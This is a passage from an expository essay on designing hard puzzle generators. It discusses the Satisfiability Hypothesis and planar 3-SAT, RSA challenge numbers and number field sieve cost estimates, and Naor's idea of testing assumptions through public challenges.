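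Most of the old conclusions still hold in a slightly weaker form. One example is planar 3-SAT, which contains only formulas whose variables and clauses can be drawn as a network without crossing lines. The old hypothesis implied that no method for solving it has a running time whose exponent grows more slowly than √*n*. The Satisfiability Hypothesis rules out an exponent that grows like *n*^0.49 or any other power of *n* below one half, but not one that grows like √*n* divided by a logarithm.

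The surviving Satisfiability Hypothesis is unproved, and it doesn't guarantee that a generator's puzzles are hard. It concerns only the hardest formulas of each length, so it could be true even in Heuristica, where typical formulas are easy to solve, or in Pessiland, where formulas planted with a known solution are easy. A generator that stores its answers needs one-way functions to make its puzzles hard, and nobody has shown that the hypothesis implies that such functions exist.

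### RSA numbers as a growing series of puzzles

A setter can keep up with better solvers by posing larger problems, as with the RSA challenge numbers. Each number is the product of two large primes. They are named after the RSA cipher, which is secure only if such products are hard to factor. Researchers factored an 829-bit number from the list in 2020, and the list has larger ones, including numbers of 896, 1,024 and 2,048 bits.

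The number field sieve is the usual method for factoring numbers of this size. By the standard estimate, it takes about 7 times as much work to factor a number with 896 binary digits as one with 829, and about 30 times as much for 1,024 digits as for 896. To go from 896 to 1,024, the setter chooses two primes that are each 64 binary digits longer and multiplies them.

Such a series is a poor test of reasoning once solvers know the method, because the next record depends largely on software and computing power. Nor is any fixed size guaranteed to stay hard. Impagliazzo warned in 1995 that nobody could choose a size for public codes that would still be safe in 20 years, and noted that researchers had recently broken the first size guessed to be safe.

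A public series of challenges is good at exposing a failing assumption. In *On Cryptographic Assumptions and Challenges*, Naor suggests classifying assumptions by how hard it is to disprove them through a public challenge. Factoring suits such a challenge because anyone can check a claimed answer with one multiplication. A subset-sum generator could have the same kind of series, with planted puzzles of 60, 80, 100 and more numbers at a density near 1. If someone solved the 100-number puzzle much sooner than expected, the designer would know to use longer lists or look for a flaw in the generator.
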